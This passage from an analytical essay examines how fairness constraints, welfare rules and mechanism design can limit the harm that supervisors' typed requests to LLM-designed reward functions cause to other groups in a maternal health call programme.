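The adjudicator reduced unintended shifts only when the user asked it to. A supervisor who doesn't know that highly educated women might lose calls has no reason to add a clause about education. An organisation could solve this by automatically adding a clause for every recorded characteristic and letting supervisors remove the ones they don't want. Showing supervisors the consequences would help too. *PRIORITY2REWARD* (Verma, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets a health worker type a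 preference and see how the resulting policy changes outcomes for different demographic groups. The researchers demonstrated it on a simulated version of an Indian mobile health programme.

Automatic clauses would still leave out anything the database doesn't record, such as whether a woman has gone to stay with her parents.

A clause against shifts also favours keeping the default policy's distribution, whether or not it is fair. In Xiong and Tambe's simulation, the default gave 78% of the calls to high-income women. If a supervisor asked to prioritise older women and added a clause against shifts between income groups, the adjudicator would favour candidates that kept this imbalance. Because the clause penalizes any change, an accidental gain for poor women would count against a candidate as much as an accidental loss. The software could instead measure the distance from a distribution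 the organisation considers fair, but somebody would have to choose and defend that distribution.

Xiong and Tambe object for a different reason. They argue that systems that write a whole new reward function, including this one, risk overriding the original goal, so their own method adds small bonuses to the existing reward. In a five-round test, total utility under their method stayed fairly stable after an initial drop, while under the Decision-Language Model it fluctuated and once fell sharply. They didn't test the adjudicator, and their objection applies less to it because a user can add total utility as a clause. But without that clause, the adjudicator does nothing to preserve the original goal.

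The person making the request also picks the social welfare function. Steep, Mild and Even each win under one of the three rules, so a supervisor who mainly cares about low-income women could try all three and keep the one that selects Steep. To prevent this, the organisation would have to fix the rule before anyone saw the results. Alternatively, it could show supervisors a few policies and ask them to justify their choice. In Kim and colleagues' test on ARMMAN data, a set of two policies came within 2% of the best result for every value of p.

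"Egalitarian" may also suggest more protection than the rule provides. The rule protects the clause with the lowest score, so a woman whom no clause describes has no influence on the result, however badly off she is. *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) applies fairness to people's own outcomes, so everyone counts, whether or not a request mentions them.

### Requests from several supervisors

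Verma and colleagues write that their system could easily handle requests from different users. The software would pool everyone's clauses and score each candidate reward function against all of them. This would help in the earlier case, where Priya's and Meera's requests were harmless separately but together took five calls away from highly educated people. The simulation would show the combined effect, and a clause protecting education would include it in the score.

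Deciding how much influence each user should have is harder. If Priya writes one clause and Meera writes three that all favour women with little schooling, Meera's preference counts three times under the utilitarian and Nash rules, though repeating a clause changes nothing under the egalitarian rule. The software could prevent this extra influence by averaging each user's scores before combining them across users. If users can also set the weights of their clauses, each should have a fixed total to divide, since otherwise everyone has a reason to exaggerate the importance of her own request.

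Even with equal influence, users can gain by exaggerating. Suppose Priya and Meera each rate three call lists out of 10, and the utilitarian rule picks the winner:

| | Income list | Compromise | Schooling list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya's true ratings | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Meera's true ratings | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Sum | 11 | **13** | 12 |
| Priya's exaggerated ratings | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Sum with Meera's true ratings | **11** | 10 | 10 |

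Priya gets her favourite list by pretending to dislike the compromise. Her true rating of the result rises from 7 to 10, while Meera's falls from 6 to 1. If Meera also exaggerates and reports 0, 4 and 10, the compromise comes last, even though it has the highest true total.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, show that this problem is very common when several groups train a shared language model. They study training that maximizes the sum of the groups' reported benefits, minus a penalty for changing the original model too much. A group that prefers some outputs to others but places at least a little value on all of them can do better by misreporting, whatever the other groups report. For example, it can understate the value of the output it likes least. Requiring each group's ratings to add up to the same total doesn't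 prevent this.

Sun and colleagues show that suitable payments can make honesty the best strategy. These payments extend the Clarke payment, so they would be a better fit for departments that share the cost of a model than for supervisors in a health programme.

In the Social Choice Language Model, Priya couldn't enter a false rating, because the software calculates the scores. She could still exaggerate in words, for example by asking for priority for "only the very poorest". She could also add a clause against shifts in education. The clause would look like concern for people her request doesn't mention, but it would count against any candidate that gave Meera what she wanted.

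One remedy is to ignore how strongly people say they feel. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analyses systems that make many choices between two options. If the system counts only which option each person prefers, and an extra vote for an option never makes it less likely to win, nobody can gain by misreporting. The proof assumes that a person's benefit from the whole system is the sum of her benefits from the separate choices. It wouldn't apply directly to a call list with a fixed number of calls, because giving one to Bina affects who else can have one.

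Another remedy is a lottery, which economists call a random dictatorship. The software picks Priya or Meera at random and uses her favourite list. Neither has any reason to lie about her ratings, since they matter only if she wins. But with equal chances, Priya's expected rating is (10 + 2) ÷ 2 = 6 and Meera's is (1 + 10) ÷ 2 = 5.5, so both expect a lower rating than under the compromise.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the lottery can lose almost all of the possible benefit. The worst cases arise when a few people care a lot about something and most people slightly prefer the opposite. The researchers found only limited losses with real people's preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, self-driving car dilemmas and chatbot answers.

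An organisation might accept a weaker guarantee. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues that complete protection against misreporting is usually too restrictive, and proposes a method that gives groups no reason to lie about their first choice. That would stop Priya from misnaming her favourite list, but she could still pretend to dislike the compromise. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) lists strategic feedback among the problems for future work on reward design.

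Honest ratings wouldn't protect people who have no say in the choice. If Priya and Meera both sincerely preferred a list with no highly educated women on it, the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian rules and the lottery would all choose that list. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that whoever sets the weights and limits in such a system has a great deal of power, and leave open who should set them.

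## Floors and limits on what a request may take away

A floor can guarantee highly educated women some calls even if Priya and Meera both want a list that leaves these women out. It is a hard constraint, so the planner can't pick a list that breaks it, however well the list scores otherwise. The adjudicator's clauses against shifts are weaker, because a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh them.

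In the ten-call example, tripling low-income people's rewards takes all five calls from highly educated people. The programme could try to prevent this with a bonus that multiplies highly educated people's rewards by 1.5. The five who would have lost their calls would then score 0.75 each and stay ahead of the next low-income people, who score 0.6. But if a supervisor raised the weight on low income from 3 to 4, those low-income people would score 0.8 and get all five calls. A floor on the number of calls to highly educated people would still hold at the higher weight.

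### Reserving three calls

If the programme reserves at least three of the ten calls for highly educated people, a weight of 3 on income moves two calls instead of five. Highly educated people then lose 1.0 engaged week rather than 2.5, and low-income people gain 0.4 rather than 1.0. No weight on income alone could reliably produce this compromise.

| Rule | Calls | Low-income people | Highly educated people | Total |
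|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default policy | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Request, no floor | 10 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Request, three calls reserved | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| Request, no group below the default | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Request, no group below the default | 15 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6.0 |

A floor on calls can fail if the weight is very high. Ten highly educated people in the example have low incomes, and each gains only 0.1 weeks from a call. Above a weight of 5, they outrank the well-off graduates who gain 0.5 weeks, so they get the three reserved calls. Highly educated people then gain 0.3 weeks in total, and the programme's total falls to 3.2, lower than with no floor at all. A floor of 1.5 engaged weeks would avoid this, but it relies on the estimated effects of calls, whereas anyone can check a floor on calls by counting the names on the list.

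### When a no-loss rule becomes a veto

A stricter rule would not let any group get less than it does under the default policy. In the ten-call example, this rule would block the request completely. Highly educated people get 2.5 weeks from their five calls and would get less from any four calls, so they would keep all five. That would leave low-income people with the five they already had.

With five extra calls, no one would be worse off than under the default list of ten. The ten people on that list would keep their calls, and five more low-income people would gain 0.2 weeks each. The programme would still need the rule, because at a weight of 3 the planner would otherwise give all 15 calls to low-income people. But if the default policy also had 15 calls, highly educated people would get about 0.5 weeks more on average.

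In general, if the default policy is already on the Pareto front for the protected groups, a no-loss rule blocks any change that would benefit one of them. The proof is short when everyone belongs to exactly one protected group and the default achieves the highest possible total. If no group may lose and the total can't increase, no group can gain.

A request can satisfy the rule only if there is slack, such as unused calls, a default list that could be better, or people outside every protected group. Real default lists probably have some slack because the Whittle index is an approximation, but an apparent improvement may just be an estimation error. The rule would also preserve an unfair default, as a clause against shifts would.

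### Guaranteeing a chance of a call

Research on fairness in restless bandits has mostly guaranteed access to help rather than results. Herlihy, Prins and colleagues (2021), in *Planning to Fairly Allocate*, present ProbFair, which gives each person i a fixed probability pᵢ of a call at every step:

ℓ ≤ pᵢ ≤ u for everyone, with p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N = K

ProbFair chooses the probabilities that maximize the time people are expected to spend in the good state, then draws K names at each step. The floor ℓ can't exceed K/N, and at that level everyone has the same chance of being drawn. ARMMAN's first field trial had about 225 calls a week for 7,668 women, which would have allowed a floor of at most about 3% a week.

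Herlihy and colleagues protect access to help because the planner controls who gets it but only indirectly controls what happens next. They tested their method, ProbFair, in simulations, including one based on patients with sleep apnoea who are supposed to use a breathing device every night. It was competitive with other methods that spread help more widely. However, it ignores each person's current state, so in a call programme it would sometimes call women who were already listening.

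Such a floor gives weak protection against a request. In the ten-call example, suppose everyone has at least a 5% chance of a call. At a weight of 3, highly educated people get about 0.5 engaged weeks instead of none, so they still lose 2.0 of their original 2.5. Even when nobody makes a request, the floor lowers the default policy's total from 5.0 to 3.55.

A programme could guarantee actual calls instead. Li and Varakantham (2022), in *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, require at least η calls to each person in every period of L steps. Their planner follows the Whittle ranking until somebody is about to miss her minimum, then gives her the last available call in that step. In a simulation with 100 people and ten calls per step, almost half never got a call without this rule.

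Requiring that everyone get two calls caused a small loss when the limit was 30 or 50 steps, but a significant one when it was 15. That isn't surprising, because 100 people would need 200 calls, and ten calls a step for 15 steps allows only 150.

ARMMAN couldn't have promised every woman a call, since its staff could make only about one call for every five women enrolled. But Li and Varakantham note that the minimum can apply to a region or community instead, much like the three reserved calls. This protects the group from exclusion, but most of its members may still get no call.

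Whom a minimum-share rule protects also depends on what an "arm" represents. *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (2026) points out that many such rules protect arms rather than individuals with different characteristics. In ARMMAN's model each arm is a woman, so protecting arms protects individual women. If the arms were kinds of message, guaranteeing each kind a minimum share wouldn't protect any particular woman.

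Sood, Jain and Gujar (2024), in *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits*, object that a universal minimum ignores how much people benefit. They make each person's chance of help proportional to her merit, which depends on how much more time she would spend in the good state if she always got help than if she never did. Always calling Asha, rather than never calling her, would raise the share of weeks in which she engages from 33% to 67%. The same change would raise Bina's share from 67% to 78%. If merit equals this increase, Asha gets 75% of the calls and Bina 25%.

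A request that doubled Bina's merit would lower Asha's share to 60%. Under a Whittle ranking, the same request would take the call from Asha altogether. Making chances proportional to merit therefore limits the damage from a moderate weight, but it also sends more calls to people who gain little. The proportional rule doesn't extend easily to several calls at once, because it could require someone's chance to exceed 100%. Sood and colleagues prove their guarantee only for one call at a time, though they also tested several.

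### Protecting the worst-off

Equal access can waste help on people who would do well anyway, so *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* considers results across groups that the planner defines in advance. It applies the adjudicator's egalitarian and Nash rules to the groups' expected rewards, V₁ to V_G. The egalitarian rule (maximin) maximizes the smallest expected reward, and the Nash rule maximizes the product of them all.

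In the paper's example, two groups share two units of help. With b units, the first group gets 2b + 1 and the second gets 4(b + 1):

| Objective | First group | Second group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Nash | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Maximin | 5 | 4 | 9 |

In a maternal health simulation with 200 mothers and 60 calls per step, these objectives made results two to four times more equal and lowered total reward by at most 15%. Total reward can fall further if the worst-off group barely responds to help, because maximin keeps allocating more help to that group. The Nash objective needed a correction because it favoured small groups.

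Both objectives protect groups that are doing badly, whether or not a request caused it, but they don't protect people from losing what they had. If highly educated women were listening more than everyone else, a maximin planner might take away their calls even if nobody had requested a change.

Other methods set an actual limit on results. *Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits with Minimum Reward Guarantee Fairness* (2025) maximizes total reward while giving each participant a minimum. It uses optimistic estimates to check the minimum while it is still learning, so participants can get slightly less than that. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims to keep the gap between two groups within a limit, even during training, but it has to start from a policy that already meets the limit. A planner can close a gap by making the better-off group worse off, so limiting the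 gap doesn't rule out spillover harms.

### Generalized Gini welfare

The generalized Gini function gives the most weight to whoever has least. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, use it to train policies that serve several users. It sorts the users' results from lowest to highest, then adds them up with decreasing weights:

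score = w₁ × lowest + w₂ × second lowest + … + w_D × highest, where w₁ > w₂ > … > w_D > 0

The function has three properties that the researchers require of a fair solution:

- **Efficiency:** the best-scoring policy is on the Pareto front.
- **Impartiality:** it doesn't matter which user gets which result.
- **Equity:** the score rises if a better-off user gives some of her benefit to a worse-off one, as long as she stays ahead.

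With weights of 2/3 and 1/3 on the two income groups, the default policy in the ten-call example scores 2.5. The list with three reserved calls scores 1.97 and the unrestricted request scores 1.17, so a planner using this score would refuse the request. But the score only discourages losses to the worst-off group and does not forbid them. A policy that gave one group 4.0 weeks and the other 2.0 would score 2.67 and beat the default, even though the second group would lose half a week.

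Siddique and colleagues tested the method in simulations of wildlife conservation, traffic lights and a data centre. Results became more even, and the researchers describe the loss in average performance as limited.

Sometimes this kind of fairness doesn't reduce the total benefit. *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a class of problems that includes restless bandits. If everyone is identical, a planner can maximize the generalized Gini score by maximizing the total, provided the planner treats people in the same situation alike. With ten calls and 100 identical women, a lottery gives each woman a 10% chance of a call and does as much good as any other way of choosing the ten. Fairness can reduce the total benefit when people differ in what they gain from a call, as they do in the original ten-call example.

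### Safe improvement over the default

Safe policy improvement is the closest match to a no-loss rule. It uses records of what happened under an existing policy to look for a new one that is unlikely to do worse. Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, extend it to several objectives, which could be the engaged weeks of different groups. A new policy is acceptable only if:

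P(for every objective k, Jₖ(new) − Jₖ(default) > −ζ) > 1 − δ

Jₖ is the expected result for objective k, ζ is the loss the organisation will tolerate, and δ is the risk of being wrong that it accepts. The software picks the acceptable policy with the highest weighted sum of expected results, using weights set by the user. Satija and colleagues designed the method partly for users who choose bad weights. A supervisor's request could change the weights but not the floor.

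In the ten-call example, a tolerance of zero would let no calls move. A tolerance slightly above 1.0 week would let two calls move, the same result as reserving three calls. The default policy always passes the tolerance test, so the software can fall back on it when no other policy is acceptable.

The method also stays close to the default where there are few records, which could make it very conservative in a programme like ARMMAN's. The Whittle index concentrated its first calls on four of the 40 clusters, so records like these contain little evidence of how calls would help people in the other clusters, and the software would be slow to redirect calls to them.

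Protecting more groups adds little statistical uncertainty, since the margin of error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of objectives. But the guarantee applies to each group's average, so individual members can still end up worse off. Satija and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid world, where it needed less data than existing methods, and on hospital data on sepsis treatment.

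### Adjusting a policy without retraining it

An organisation may want to add a fairness rule to a system it has already trained. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, leave the trained policy as it is and add a separate neural network, called a critic. The critic scores each possible action by how much it should raise the generalized Gini score. The software then adjusts the policy's choices:

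new probability of an action ∝ old probability × exp(critic's score ÷ β)

A smaller β gives the critic more influence. The critic's input has to include how much each group has received so far, because that determines which group should get the next unit of help. If one group has received 10 units and another 2, the next should go to the group with 2. The researchers train the critic on recorded runs of the old policy with some random actions mixed in.

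In a simulation of two endangered species, the adjusted policies produced the most even results and kept total reward competitive. In another simulation, an agent was supposed to balance its harvest of four crops. Adjusting one policy raised its total reward from 700 to 804, but its lowest crop returned only 0.03. A policy retrained for fairness got 52 from its lowest crop and 483 in total. The adjustment may have done so little for the neglected crop because it multiplies existing probabilities, so an action the old policy almost never takes is likely to stay rare.

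Siddique and colleagues also prove a "welfare floor", which means that a policy's generalized Gini score is at least its total reward times the smallest weight. This floor does not guarantee any group a minimum reward. In the ten-call example, the unrestricted request has a total reward of 3.5 and the smallest weight is 1/3, so the floor is 1.17. The request's score equals this floor, even though highly educated people get nothing.

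### Written advice on Ethiopian health posts

A guarantee can also protect a programme's total while people follow written advice. Ethiopia's Ministry of Health is upgrading rural health posts, but it can afford only some of the upgrades. Officials want as many people as possible to live within two hours' walk of one, and they also have local knowledge that a map doesn't show. Trabelsi, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia*, worked with the ministry and the Ethiopian Public Health Institute on a system that combines the two:

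1. An algorithm picks sites one at a time, always taking the one that covers the most additional people.
2. A language model reads the advice and proposes how many upgrades each district should get. It can move at most two facilities per round.
3. The algorithm chooses sites again, now guided by the district numbers.
4. The language model sees how coverage changed and revises its proposal.

Two settings between 0 and 1 limit how far the advice can reduce coverage. The setting α determines how many of the sites must meet a coverage standard, and β determines how close those sites must come to the best one available. The system guarantees:

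coverage ≥ (1 − e^(−αβ)) × the best possible coverage

If both settings are 1, the system guarantees 63% of the best possible coverage. Lowering α to 0.5 reduces this to 39%, and lowering it to 0 removes the guarantee. The researchers set α to 0 when comparing ways of giving the language model feedback. They report that the results met the guarantee, but any result would have met it with α at 0.

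The guarantee doesn't protect any particular district. In a worked example with two districts, the advice assigns all three upgrades to the first. The algorithm begins by picking a site in the second district that covers 10 units of population. It then follows the advice and picks sites in the first district that cover 4 and 3, although the second district still has a site that would cover 8.

In tests with population data from three regions, coverage fell as the allocations followed the advice more closely. Trabelsi and colleagues consider this justified when, for example, experts want to help districts with poor health. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both the advice, 20 sentences imitating experts who disagreed, and the function that scored how well each allocation followed it. The tests therefore don't show whether real experts would accept the results.

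A version for yearly budgets protects districts more firmly. It treats the facilities chosen in earlier years as each district's minimum, so new advice can affect only how the new money is spent. A call programme starts a new list every week, but it could similarly limit how many calls a request can change. If a request could move at most two of the ten calls, highly educated people would lose no more than 1.0 week.

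### Expiry dates, previews and staged release

An organisation can also limit how long a request lasts. If every week were like the one in the ten-call example, highly educated people would lose 130 engaged weeks to a request that ran for a year. If the request expired after four weeks, they would lose only 10 unless somebody renewed it. Renewal would also give the supervisor a reason to check whether the people she wanted to help still needed priority.

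Instagram's boost for a newly added interest and "Dear Algo" requests on Threads already expire, but Meta's published results don't show whether expiry reduces other creators' losses. Nobody seems to have tested expiry dates in a programme that rations help.

Before the supervisor confirmed her request, a preview would show her who would lose and how much. PRIORITY2REWARD, which shows health workers how a preference changes outcomes for different groups, demonstrates that this is feasible in a simulated programme. An experiment that showed previews to only some supervisors could test whether seeing the losses leads them to change their requests.

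Staged release means applying a request to a small part of the programme first. ARMMAN tested its calling system in a trial before routine use, but never tested typed requests, because the system didn't accept them.

Suppose ARMMAN used 200 of its 1,000 weekly calls for a trial, with 100 for a random group of women under the default list and 100 for another group under the requested list. The other 800 calls would follow the default list during the trial. If the request moved half of the calls, each group would contain about 50 women whom only the default list would call. That is more than the 30 or so per group needed to detect a fall in engagement from 40% to 10%. The programme could decide beforehand how large a loss would cancel the request. The trial would still miss a small loss for each of thousands of women, so the programme would need to monitor the full release too.
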